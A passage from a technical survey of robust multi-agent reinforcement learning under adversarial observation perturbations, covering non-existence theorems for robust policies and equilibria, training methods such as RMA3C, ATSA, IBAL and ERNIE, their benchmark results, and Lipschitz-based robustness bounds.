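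Han and colleagues show why this matters with a small game that has two states and two agents, each choosing action $a$ or $b$. In $s_1$, the team earns a reward of 1 and moves to $s_2$ if the agents choose the same action. If they choose different actions, it earns nothing and stays in $s_1$. In $s_2$, the team earns 1 and stays there if the agents choose different actions. If they choose the same action, it earns nothing and returns to $s_1$. Each agent's adversary can report either state to it at any time. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, earning 1 at every step gives a discounted return of $1/(1-0.99)=100$.

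If the reports are true, the best policy is to match on the report $s_1$ and differ on the report $s_2$, which earns 100 from both states. For example, agent 1 can always choose $a$ while agent 2 chooses $a$ on $s_1$ and $b$ on $s_2$. If the adversaries always report the opposite state, this policy earns 0 from both states, and the best policy is to differ on $s_1$ and match on $s_2$. Each fixed reporting pattern defines a Dec-POMDP that the team can solve perfectly. However, the solution to one is the worst possible policy in the other, and the adversaries choose the pattern after the team commits to a policy.

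### Why no joint policy is best from every state

The same game has no joint policy with the highest worst-case value from both states.

| Joint policy | Worst-case value from $s_1$ | Worst-case value from $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Match on report $s_1$, differ on report $s_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 always $a$, agent 2 always $b$ | 0 | 100 |
| Both always $a$ | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Each agent flips a coin | 50 | 50 |

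When the agents always differ, the team never leaves its starting state, so it earns nothing if it starts in $s_1$ and 1 per step if it starts in $s_2$. When they always match, the team alternates between the states and earns 1 every second step. The discounted return is then $1/(1-\gamma^2)\approx50.25$ from $s_1$ and $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)\approx49.75$ from $s_2$, where the first reward comes one step later. With coin flips, the agents match half the time, regardless of the reports.

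To earn 100 from $s_2$ in the worst case, the agents would have to choose different actions at every step, for every pair of reports the adversaries could send in $s_2$. The adversaries can send the same pairs in $s_1$, where the agents would also choose different actions and earn nothing. Since coin flips earn 50 from $s_1$, no policy is best from both states. Han and colleagues' first non-existence theorem is the general result that a state-adversarial Markov game doesn't always have a joint policy $\pi^*$ with $\bar V_{\pi^*}(s)\ge\bar V_\pi(s)$ for every policy $\pi$ and every state $s$.

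The trade-off can be calculated exactly for agents that ignore their reports. If they match with probability $q$, then

$$V(s_1)=\frac{q}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+2\gamma q)},\qquad V(s_2)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-V(s_1).$$

The two values always add up to 100, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. At $q=0.01$, for example, the team earns about 33.6 from $s_1$ and 66.4 from $s_2$. Agents that use their reports can't do better, because the adversaries can send the same pair of reports at every step. The agents then match with the same probability in both states, as if they were ignoring the reports.

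When agents receive separate reports, the adversaries can also show them different states, which is impossible against a single agent. Suppose agent 1 chooses $a$ on $s_1$ and $b$ on $s_2$, and agent 2 does the reverse. They choose different actions whenever they receive the same report, but both choose $a$ if agent 1 sees $s_1$ and agent 2 sees $s_2$. Their worst-case value is 0 from both states. Han and colleagues assign a worst-case value of 100 from $s_2$ to every pair of deterministic policies that choose different actions on the same report, but this is correct only for pairs in which both agents ignore their reports. Of the 16 deterministic joint policies, 12 have a worst-case value of 0 from both states. The counterexample still works because the policies it compares ignore the reports.

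### Equilibria that hold from every state

An equilibrium is a weaker requirement than a best policy. Han and colleagues define a robust total Nash equilibrium as a pair $(\pi^*,\chi^*)$ where, from every state, no agent can raise its value by changing only its own policy, and no adversary can lower its agent's value by changing only its own reports. Their second non-existence theorem is that such a pair doesn't always exist.

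In ordinary Markov games, and in games with uncertain rewards or transitions, researchers prove that an equilibrium exists by finding one for each state and combining them into one policy. Han and colleagues showed that each state of their game also has an equilibrium when the $N$ agents and $N$ adversaries are treated as $2N$ players. However, these equilibria can't be combined into one policy when two states require different responses to the same observation.

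Han and colleagues' counterexample changes one rule of the two-state game, so that matching in $s_1$ keeps the team in $s_1$. Always matching earns 100 from $s_1$, and always differing earns 100 from $s_2$. They conclude that no policy can be an equilibrium from both states. This argument has a gap, because a team can be in equilibrium while earning less than it could. If both agents flip coins, they match half the time, and neither can change that alone. The reports have no effect on the coin flips. No agent or adversary can change the value of 50 by deviating, so the coin flips are an equilibrium from both states.

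The theorem is still true, because it follows from the single-agent case. With one agent and one adversary, an equilibrium that held from every state would give the agent a policy that maximizes worst-case value from every state. Zhang and colleagues' three-state example has no such policy. Adding teammates whose actions have no effect extends the result to a team of any size.

### Averaging over the starting states

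Han and colleagues therefore give up on finding a policy that is best from every state. A robust agent policy maximises the worst-case value averaged over the distribution of initial states:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\ \sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\,\bar V_\pi(s_0).$$

Despite its name, this is a policy for the whole team. Since the same set of adversary policies minimizes the value from every state, the sum equals $\min_\chi\sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0)$. The criterion is therefore the usual max-min objective with a random starting state.

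In a game with finitely many states and actions, some joint policy for the agents achieves the maximum worst-case return. A memoryless policy is a list of probabilities, and each term of the discounted return changes continuously with them. The term for step $t$ is at most $\gamma^t$ times the largest possible reward, so the late terms are negligible for all policies at once and the whole return is continuous. The minimum return over the adversaries' policies, which are also lists of probabilities, is continuous too. The agents' possible joint policies form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum. This proof gives no way to compute the robust policy. To look for one in larger problems, Han and colleagues trained agents and adversaries together with an algorithm called RMA3C.

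A policy can have the best average and still earn nothing from some starting states. In the original two-state game, suppose that 40% of episodes start in $s_1$. The two worst-case values add up to at most 100, so the best average is 60, which the team achieves by always differing. It then earns nothing in the 40% of episodes that start in $s_1$. If 60% of episodes start in $s_1$ instead, the best memoryless policy is always to match, which averages 50.05, while always differing would average 40. The choice of policy therefore depends on an estimate of how often each starting state occurs, and an attacker who can influence the starting state can exploit that dependence.

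A designer could instead maximise the lowest worst-case value over all starting states. In the two-state game this selects coin flips, which earn 50 from either state, and the same continuity argument shows that a maximum exists. However, an unlikely starting state can then determine the whole policy. Han and colleagues' average weights each starting state by its probability, which makes sense when failures matter only in proportion to how often they happen.

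### An existence result and its conditions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) keeps an equilibrium as its solution, partly because agents with separate rewards have no single average to maximise. In its Markov game with state perturbation adversaries (MG-SPA), each agent can have its own reward, and that agent's adversary receives the negative of it. Adversary $i$ takes an action $b_i$, and a perturbation function combines this with the true state $s$ to produce the state reported to agent $i$, $\hat s_i=f(s,b_i)$. A robust equilibrium is again a set of policies from which no agent or adversary can gain by deviating alone, whatever the starting state.

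Their theorem states that a robust equilibrium exists under several conditions. Some are standard, such as finite sets of states and actions, bounded rewards and rules that don't change over time. The theorem also requires all agents to share one reward, because the proof turns the game into a two-player zero-sum game. It therefore doesn't cover separate rewards, the case for which He and colleagues had preferred an equilibrium to a max-min solution.

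The remaining condition is that, for any fixed state $s$, the function $f(s,\cdot)$ must be a bijection, so exactly one adversary action produces each report. As written, two true states can still produce the same report. For example, the adversary may report $s_2$ in both $s_1$ and $s_2$. But He and colleagues take the condition to imply that a deterministic adversary permutes the states, so that each report comes from exactly one true state. An agent that knew the permutation could then decode every report. Han and colleagues proved that if the permutation is also fixed, the game is an ordinary Markov game with relabelled states.

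A real attacker has little reason to preserve information in this way. Suppose an agent has to distinguish a distance of 0.45 from one of 0.55. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can hide the difference by reporting 0.50 in both cases. Restricting the attacker to permutations rules this out, although merging states is one of the simplest ways to do harm. A sensor that rounds its readings also merges different states. He and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't always hold in real applications, but defend them as making a first analysis possible.

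A single-agent version of the two-state game, in which the agent chooses directly between "match" and "differ", also casts doubt on the theorem itself. He and colleagues treat a single agent as a special case of their model, and this game meets all their stated conditions. The agent can guarantee 100 from $s_2$ by always choosing "differ", and 50 from $s_1$ by flipping a coin. An equilibrium policy would have to guarantee at least as much from each state. But to guarantee 100 from $s_2$ under both true and swapped reports, it must choose "differ" on both reports, and it then earns nothing from $s_1$. True and swapped reports are both permutations, so the conflict remains under the stronger reading of the condition. It disappears only if the adversary is limited to one fixed permutation and therefore has no choice to make.

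Han and colleagues, who include everyone on He and colleagues' six-author paper, cite the existence result but reject the equilibrium as a solution because adversaries can still corrupt it. Their main support for this objection is the conflict between states. Another weakness is that the definition of an equilibrium considers only one deviation at a time, whereas several adversaries may change their reports together.

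In an invented example, two robots arrive at a crossing that is clear or blocked at random, and each enters or waits. If both enter a clear crossing, they earn 1. If both enter a blocked one, they lose 10. Any other combination earns 0. Each robot enters when its report says "clear" and waits when it says "blocked". Both adversaries always report "blocked", so both robots wait and earn 0. This is an equilibrium because neither robot can gain by entering alone, and neither adversary can do harm by sending one robot in alone. But if both adversaries report "clear" at a blocked crossing, the robots lose 10. The worst-case value $\bar V_\pi$ includes such joint attacks, so a robust agent policy would always keep at least one robot waiting, which guarantees 0.

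### Policies with memory

All the policies so far respond only to the current report, and this restriction can lower the worst-case reward. If the two-state game always starts in $s_1$, the best memoryless policy earns 50.25 in the worst case. Agents that can count steps earn 100 without using the reports, by matching on the first step and differing on every later step. The same plan earns nothing from $s_2$, so memory doesn't remove the trade-off between starting states.

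He et al. extend their existence theorem to policies that use a fixed number of recent reports. Kaplowitz et al. (September 2026) let both sides use everything they have seen, but consider only one agent against one adversary. They prove that an equilibrium exists for any given distribution of starting states. They also prove that the agent's equilibrium policies are exactly those with the highest worst-case return for that distribution, so choosing between an equilibrium and a max-min solution makes no difference in this setting.

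They also proved that, even with unlimited memory, no single policy is always best from every starting state. The proof reuses the three-state example. To earn anything from state 1, the agent must at some point take action 2 after receiving only reports of state 1. If the starting state is 3, the adversary can send the same reports. The agent then takes action 2 in state 3, where it is wrong, and loses the perfect score that always taking action 1 would have guaranteed. More memory doesn't help because the agent remembers only reports, and the adversary can fabricate all of them.

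Kaplowitz and colleagues compute an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its strategy alone. They split each time step into two, so that the adversary first chooses a report and the agent then chooses an action. This turns the problem into a type of game in which only one player sees the state, and they adapt an existing solver for such games. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game and stops when the bounds are at most $\epsilon$ apart. They prove that the adapted solver terminates and that the resulting strategies form an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

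Memory can help either the agent or the adversary. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues solved by hand, the agent's value was 0.25 when neither side had memory and 0 when both did, because the adversary could adapt its reports to the agent's first action. Memory helped the agent instead in a version of the Atari game Freeway shortened to 12 decisions. The agent's value there was 0.817 when both sides had memory and about 0.759 when neither did, compared with 0.857 without an adversary. The researchers started the game from one of two screens similar enough for the adversary to pass one off as the other, because in the standard version of this test a fixed sequence of moves was optimal and the agent didn't need to see the screen.

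The computation grows quickly with the length of the game. On randomly generated games with four actions, every two additional steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30. A game with ten steps and 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds and 8.6 gigabytes of memory on one processor core. Freeway took about two seconds because many of its states could be merged.

The equivalence between max-min policies and equilibria remains unproven for teams whose agents make their random choices independently, as they normally do with decentralised execution. For episodes of finite length, the proof starts from an equilibrium in which each side draws a complete plan at random before the episode. A team could do the same if its members shared the random draw. The proof then converts the draw into separate random choices at each step, which is possible only for a player that remembers everything it has seen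 and done. A team whose members receive different reports has no such memory, because no agent knows what its teammates saw.

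## Training a team against a learned observation attacker

Researchers usually look for a robust joint policy by training the team against an attacker that learns alongside it. Zhang and colleagues introduced this form of adversarial training for single agents as alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). ATLA's attacker is a policy that keeps learning as the agent changes, which makes it stronger than the attacks used in earlier adversarial training. Han and colleagues' algorithm, RMA3C, applies the idea to a team.

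### The training loop of RMA3C

The name stands for Robust Multi-Agent Adversarial Actor-Critic. Each agent $i$ has an actor network, which is its policy $\pi_i$, and an adversary network $\chi_i$, which falsifies what that agent sees. A critic network $Q(s,a)$ estimates the team's return when the agents take joint action $a$ in the true state $s$. (The main text gives each agent its own critic, while the appendix describes a single central one. With a shared reward, both versions estimate the same quantity.)

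Training repeats the following steps:

1. Each adversary reads the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta_i$. The algorithm projects $s+\Delta_i$ into the perturbation set, here an $\ell_\infty$ budget around $s$, and this gives the report $\hat s_i$.
2. Each actor chooses an action based on its own report, with some random exploration added.
3. The environment carries out the joint action from the true state and returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The algorithm stores $(s,a,r,s')$ in a buffer of past experience, without the reports.
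4. The critic learns from a random batch of stored experience. Its estimate $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $r+\gamma Q'(s',a')$, where $Q'$ is a slowly changing copy of the critic. Similar copies of the actors and adversaries supply the next joint action $a'$.
5. The actors change their weights to raise the critic's estimate, and the adversaries change theirs to lower it.
6. The slow copies move 1% of the way towards the current networks.

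The critic is needed only during training, so it can use the true state. It doesn't need the reports, because a false report affects the return only through the action it causes.

Step 5 is called gradient descent ascent (GDA). Let $\theta_i$ be the actor's weights and $\phi_i$ the adversary's. For a deterministic actor with $a_i=\pi_i(\hat s_i)$, the chain rule gives

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\eta_\theta\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_i}\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial\theta_i},\qquad
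\phi_i\leftarrow\phi_i-\eta_\phi\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_i}\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial\hat s_i}\frac{\partial\hat s_i}{\partial\phi_i},$$

where $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\phi$ are the step sizes. Suppose the critic rates a push to the left as better for agent 1 than a push to the right. The actor's update makes agent 1 more likely to push left when it receives this report. The adversary's update changes the report so that the current actor is less likely to push left. The adversary therefore uses the actor's gradients.

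### RMAAC and agents with separate rewards

He et al. also pair every agent with an adversary in their robust multi-agent actor-critic (RMAAC), but they aim for an equilibrium instead of the best average worst case. Agents can have separate rewards, so each has its own value function $q_i(s,a,b)$, which takes both the agents' actions $a$ and the adversaries' joint action $b$ as inputs. Adversary $i$ tries to lower agent $i$'s return, whereas all of RMA3C's adversaries try to lower the same team return. In a fully cooperative task, the two objectives are the same.

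He and colleagues report that RMAAC outperformed several standard and robust methods in a number of benchmark environments with state uncertainty. They also present a Q-learning algorithm, RMAQ, prove that it converges, and confirm the convergence in a two-player game. They don't claim the same guarantee for RMAAC, which they designed for problems with many states and actions. RMAQ's guarantee also concerns the robust equilibrium, and the single-agent version of the two-state game raises doubt about whether that equilibrium exists.

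### Why training may not settle

In the two-state game, a team that trusts its reports does well until the adversaries learn to swap them. The team then learns to treat each report as reversed, and the adversaries can respond by reporting truthfully again, so both sides have a reason to keep switching.

A simplified version shows what GDA does in this situation. Let $x$ measure how far the team trusts its reports and $y$ how truthful they are, with negative values for distrust and for swapped reports. If the return is $xy$, the team raises it and the adversaries lower it through

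$$x\leftarrow x+\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta x.$$

The solution is $x=y=0$, where the team ignores its reports. But every update multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the team and the attacker spiral away from the solution. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance from the solution grows by 64% in 100 updates. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

With neural networks, GDA may also reach a point where no small change to the adversary lowers the return, even though a very different adversary would lower it a lot. Han and colleagues acknowledge that GDA isn't guaranteed to converge, but use it because it is one of the most common methods for such problems.

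The max-min objective also pairs each possible team policy with its worst adversary, so the adversaries should adapt as quickly as the team's policy changes. In RMA3C's listed settings, the learning rate is 0.01 for the agents and 0.001 for the adversaries. The team may therefore spend much of its training facing adversaries that have not yet adapted to its latest policy.

Developers can keep the attacker fixed so that the team doesn't have to keep adapting to a changing one. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* replaces part of each training batch with observations perturbed by a fixed attacker. It then selects the saved version of the team that scores best on a separate set of attacked validation cases, even if another version scores better without an attack. This selection also helps when performance under attack rises and falls during training. However, a fixed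 attacker gives the team more opportunity to learn patterns specific to that attacker.

### Overfitting to one attacker

Suppose an attacker with a budget of 0.1 always reports landmarks 0.1 too far to the right. A team can learn to aim 0.1 to the left of every report, which cancels the attack. If the next attacker shifts landmarks to the left, the team misses them by 0.2, and it misses by 0.1 when there is no attacker. A team that aimed at the reported positions would miss by 0.1 under either attack and not at all without one. In this invented example, training against one attacker doubles the worst error and makes the team miss even when there is no attack.

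A learning attacker would eventually change direction, but it may do so too late or get stuck in one pattern. Measuring the team's return against the attacker it trained with won't reveal this problem, because the team has learned to handle that attacker. Return against a different attacker can be much lower, as it was for the Ant agent that withstood one learned attacker but not PA-AD.

### RMA3C in cooperative navigation

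In 2022, Han and colleagues compared RMA3C with MADDPG, the method of Lowe and colleagues; M3DDPG, which prepares each agent for worst-case actions by the others; and MAPPO, a multi-agent version of a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They saved the adversaries from the end of RMA3C's training and used them to attack the teams trained with all four methods. The table gives the mean reward in cooperative navigation with three agents.

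| Method | No perturbation | Random perturbation | RMA3C's trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −388.59 | −487.67 | −537.56 |
| M3DDPG | −390.94 | −478.96 | −515.85 |
| MAPPO | −381.70 | −523.83 | −572.39 |
| RMA3C | not reported | −390.20 | −400.82 |

Under attack, RMA3C's loss was 22% smaller than that of M3DDPG, the next best method. Its reward under random perturbation was close to MADDPG's without perturbation, which suggests that robustness didn't lower its reward much. But there is no result for RMA3C without perturbation, so the comparison doesn't measure that reduction directly.

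The attack was also very strong. The listed budget lets the adversary shift each coordinate by up to 1.0, and agents and landmarks in common versions of this task start in a square two units wide. In the running example, the adversary could report agent 2 exactly on landmark 1 by shifting its observed position 0.8 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. The results are therefore weak evidence about performance under small sensor errors.

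The main weakness is that the adversaries came from RMA3C's own training. RMA3C's agents had trained against them, or against earlier versions of them, and may have learned to handle their particular attacks. The adversaries had learned to exploit RMA3C's policies, so they weren't necessarily the worst possible for the other teams either. Han and colleagues report no test, in the main text or the appendix, that freezes each team's finished policies and trains a new attacker against them from scratch. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test for single agents. Without it, −400.82 is only an upper bound on RMA3C's worst-case reward.

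Han and colleagues also trained the other methods while the saved adversaries perturbed their states, so they could adapt. MADDPG's reward over the last 1,000 training episodes was still −548.80, compared with −401.7 for RMA3C. This is surprising because fixed adversaries turn the game into a Dec-POMDP that a team can learn to play. One possible reason is that MADDPG's critic takes the agents' observations as input. If those were already perturbed, it learned from corrupted data while RMA3C's critic received the true state. Some of RMA3C's advantage would then have come from its critic's more accurate input and not from learning against an adaptive attacker.

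RMA3C's advantage was smaller in a larger team. With six agents, it earned a reward of −3,079 under its trained adversaries, compared with −3,122 for MAPPO and −3,405 for MADDPG. Its negative reward was 1.4% smaller in magnitude than MAPPO's, compared with 30% smaller in the three-agent task.

### An attacker that varies its attacks

One way to reduce overfitting is to make the attacker less predictable. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods often overfit to the perturbations they train on. Their method, Adversarial Training with Stochastic Adversary (ATSA), splits the attacker's task much like PA-AD does. A "stochastic director" chooses how the agents' policies should change, and a generator produces the false observations. An additional loss measures the gap between the changes the director chose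 and those the false observations caused.

The director has two aims, to lower the team's reward and to keep its own choices varied. A standard way to combine them is to maximise

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(-r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal H(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is the director's policy and $\mathcal H$ is its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts.

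For example, suppose three attacks would reduce the team's reward by 10, 9 and 2 points in a one-step problem. An attacker that only minimises reward always chooses the first. With $\alpha=1$, the best director chooses each attack with probability proportional to $e^{\text{damage}}$, which gives about 73%, 27% and 0.02%. The team then practises against both serious attacks and hardly ever faces the weak one.

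Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum and leads to the optimal adversary. This result concerns the attacker's learning, so it doesn't by itself show that the attacker and the team converge when both keep changing. They report that ATSA withstood diverse perturbations in StarCraft II and autonomous-driving tasks, outperformed earlier methods and still performed very well without an attack.

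An attacker may also have an unexpected aim. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, model a continuous range of attacker types, each with its own objective. They look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every player acts optimally given its beliefs about the others and updates those beliefs from what it observes. To make the equilibrium computable, they group the attackers' possible policies by performance.

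### Attacking the dependence between agents

RMA3C's adversaries and ATSA's director both try to lower the team's return. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes an attacker that tries to stop agents from influencing each other. One reason is that QMIX's value estimates are unreliable for actions the team wouldn't normally choose, as Lin and colleagues had found when they attacked a StarCraft team. Attackers that minimise those estimates often just make units move back and forth.

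The framework, IBAL, measures influence by mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If two units always attack the same enemy as each other, choosing each of two enemies half the time, one unit's action completely reveals the other's, and the mutual information is one bit. If one unit always retreats, its action reveals nothing about the other's, and the mutual information is zero.

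At the start of each episode, IBAL randomly divides the team into groups $G_1$ and $G_2$, with at most half the agents in $G_1$. The influence of $G_2$'s actions on $G_1$ is

$$I(o'_{G_1},a_{G_1};a_{G_2}\mid h)=I(o'_{G_1};a_{G_2}\mid a_{G_1},h)+I(a_{G_1};a_{G_2}\mid h),$$

where $o'$ is the next observation and $h$ is the agents' history. The first term on the right measures how much $G_2$'s actions affect what $G_1$ sees next. The second measures how closely the two groups' actions depend on each other.

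To reduce the first term, the attacker sets the most informative inputs to zero. In a battle between two teams of eight marines, with one marine in $G_1$, it removes 35 of that marine's 80 inputs, largely the ones that show its teammates. The implementation masks inputs in both directions, so each group loses sight of the other. To reduce the second term, the attacker sometimes overrides the actions of agents in $G_1$, usually making them retreat. The overrides become more frequent during training once the team wins at least 80% of its episodes.

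Computed exactly, the second term is zero under decentralised execution, whatever the policies are. Agents make any random choices independently, so once all their histories are known, one agent's action gives no further information about another's. Lee and colleagues estimate the term with a learned model, and their estimate may still show dependence because the model can't reconstruct the policies perfectly from the histories. The attack is therefore better understood as a heuristic for separating teammates.

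IBAL also doesn't try to solve the max-min objective, because its attacker doesn't minimize the return. Lee and colleagues prove that, for fixed attackers, the task under attack is equivalent to another Dec-POMDP, so the team can be trained on it with an ordinary algorithm. Most of the experiments use QMIX.

Lee and colleagues compared IBAL with ordinary QMIX and seven robust versions of QMIX in six StarCraft II battles. The table shows win rates in the eight-marine battle for five of the nine methods. WALL trains against the Wolfpack attack, which overrides one unit's actions and then those of other units, such as the ones whose behaviour changes most in response.

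| Training method | No attack | FGSM | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 92.8% | 75.7% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| QMIX with FGSM attacks | 98.0% | 96.5% | 41.7% | 10.4% |
| QMIX with ATLA's learned attacker | 92.7% | 90.3% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| WALL | 96.5% | 92.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% |
| IBAL | 99.3% | 95.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% |

The team trained with FGSM attacks handled those attacks well but almost always lost under the interaction-breaking attack. Across the six battles, IBAL won 78% to 92% of its games under the interaction-breaking attack, while the best competing method in each battle won between 5% and 39%.

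The interaction-breaking attack is also much stronger than the FGSM attack in this comparison. FGSM changes each of one agent's inputs by 0.1, while the other removes whole blocks of inputs and overrides actions. The lower win rates therefore don't show that targeting interaction does more damage at the same attack budget.

Like RMA3C against its own adversaries, IBAL has an advantage here because it trained against this kind of attack. The test attacks used new random seeds and overrode actions at the lowest rate used in training. Results were mixed under attacks that IBAL hadn't trained against. FGSM training gave a higher win rate under FGSM in five of the six battles, and WALL did better under Wolfpack in four, though IBAL was never more than 14 percentage points behind. In all six battles, IBAL did better under random perturbations than the teams trained on them. It also beat ROMANCE,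 which trains against a varied set of attackers that override agents' actions, under ROMANCE's own attack. None of the other methods performed well under all the attacks.

Lee and colleagues also disabled one randomly chosen unit. With eight marines, IBAL won 87% of its games, against 25% for WALL, the next best method. Healthier marines moved to the front while weaker ones fell back. The 87% may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had used the same eight-marine test to choose how many inputs the attacker should mask and how many agents $G_1$ could contain. When one of three marines was disabled, IBAL won only 25% of its games.

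Training with IBAL did not visibly reduce performance in undisturbed StarCraft battles. IBAL won at least 98.6% of its games in all six battles and did slightly better than QMIX in each, although a small reduction would be hard to detect with win rates this high. Differences are easier to see in SMACv2, a harder version with random unit types and starting positions. IBAL won between 52% and 78% of its undisturbed games there, against 45% to 61% for QMIX. Under the interaction-breaking attack, its win rate fell to between 33% and 50%, still higher than that of any other method tested.

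## Smooth policies and certified bounds

Adversarial training prepares a team for the attacks it meets during training, but a new attacker may still find a different weakness. Another approach limits how much any small change to an observation can alter an agent's behaviour, whatever the attacker's goal.

### Lipschitz policies

A policy is Lipschitz if some constant $L_\pi$ limits how fast its action probabilities change with its input:

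$$\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid o)-\pi(\cdot\mid o')\rVert_1\le L_\pi\,\lVert o-o'\rVert .$$

The left side adds up the changes in probability over all actions. A smaller constant means a smoother policy.

Suppose an agent chooses between a landmark on its left and one on its right. Its input $x$ is how much farther away the right landmark is, and it goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-kx})$, which makes $L_\pi=k/2$. An attacker can shift $x$ by 0.1. Changing $x$ from 0.05 to −0.05 lowers the probability of going left from 88% to 12% if $k=40$, but only from 55% to 45% if $k=4$. The smoother agent, with $k=4$, does worse without an attacker, though. When the left landmark is nearer by 0.3, it still goes right 23% of the time, while the agent with $k=40$ almost never does.

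### Penalising changes in behaviour

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, added a smoothness penalty to the training of single agents. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, extended the idea to teams with a method called ERNIE. Its penalty for agent $i$ at observation $o$ is

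$$R_i(o;\theta_i)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} D\big(\pi_{\theta_i}(o+\delta),\,\pi_{\theta_i}(o)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the agent's policy network. The distance $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, or the ordinary distance between actions if the policy is deterministic. Training minimises

$$-J(\pi_\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i}\mathbb E_o\big[R_i(o;\theta_i)\big],$$

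where $J(\pi_\theta)$ is the return without an attack and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The inner maximum has no exact formula for a neural network, so ERNIE approximates it much as PGD does, but follows the gradient of $D$. (With the KL divergence, the search must start from a nonzero change, because the gradient at zero is zero.) The policy then takes one step to reduce the regularised loss. The search for the worst change needs no learned attacker, because it maximises only the shift in the policy's output and doesn't use rewards. However, this means an agent is penalised as much for switching between two equally good actions as for switching to a disastrous one.

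Bukharin and colleagues found this training unstable, partly because the agents are also adapting to each other. They therefore treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response. The policy is the leader. The perturbation after $K$ steps, $\delta^K$, depends on the policy's weights, and the gradient takes this into account:

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial\delta^K}\,\frac{d\delta^K}{d\theta}.$$

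The usual method keeps only the first term, and so treats the perturbation as fixed when the policy changes. In cooperative navigation, 50 episodes took 1.83 seconds with ERNIE, 1.13 with MADDPG and 3.25 with M3DDPG.

### What the theorem guarantees

Bukharin and colleagues prove that smoothness limits the damage from false observations. Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that the policy is Lipschitz everywhere and that no perturbation is larger than $\epsilon$. The value under attack, $V^{\tilde\pi}$, then satisfies

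$$\big|V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\tilde\pi}(s)\big|\le\frac{2L_\pi\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound holds even if the attacker plans over the whole episode and the environment is not smooth. The proof compares the same team with and without the attack. At each step, the attack changes the action probabilities by at most $L_\pi\epsilon$, so after $t$ steps the state distributions differ by at most $tL_\pi\epsilon$. Summing the discounted differences gives the bound.

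The bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.95$, $L_\pi=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it allows a loss of 160, although returns between −20 and 20 can't differ by more than 40. To guarantee a loss of at most 2, $L_\pi$ would have to be 0.025. The action probabilities of such an agent would change by a total of at most 0.05 as it crossed a square two units wide, so it would hardly react to its position. Bukharin and colleagues treat a team as a single agent with a joint action. The changes in each agent's policy can then add up, so three agents with $L_\pi=2$ may behave like a single policy with $L_\pi=6$ when the attacker can shift every agent's observation by the full budget.

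Under a second theorem, smooth policies can be nearly optimal if rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the state. For any $\nu>0$, some policy is within $2\nu/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal and has a constant of at most $|A|\log|A|\,L_Q/\nu$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $L_Q$ limits how fast Q-values change. With five actions, $L_Q=20$ and $\gamma=0.95$, a policy within 2 points of optimal may have a constant of about 3,200. At that value, the first theorem limits the damage to 2 points only for budgets below a millionth. These theorems don't establish that a policy can be both good and robust at useful budgets, though such policies may well exist.

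The condition on transitions also excludes noise-free motion. In a noise-free simulator, two slightly different states usually lead to different next states with certainty, so their transition probabilities are as far apart as possible. Bukharin and colleagues nevertheless give the physics simulator MuJoCo as an example of a smooth environment.

Training does not reveal the finished network's Lipschitz constant, because the smoothness penalty covers only observations that come up in training. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, as *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026), which trains small drones to keep apart under GPS spoofing, uses a bound that is easier to estimate. If the expected KL divergence between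 decisions on true and corrupted inputs is at most $B$, the expected loss per decision is at most $Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$, where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest Q-value. For $B=0.005$, this is 10% of $Q_{\max}$. However, estimating $B$ with an approximate attack may give too low a value.

### ERNIE under noise and changed dynamics

Bukharin and colleagues trained four agents without disturbances to control traffic lights on a two-by-two grid, then tested them under changed conditions. The table shows mean rewards when the underlying algorithm was COMA, a standard multi-agent method.

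| Training | Undisturbed | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1.0 | Cars at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | −93.97 | −108.05 | −113.24 | −108.45 |
| ERNIE | −78.39 | −86.37 | −102.45 | −91.73 |
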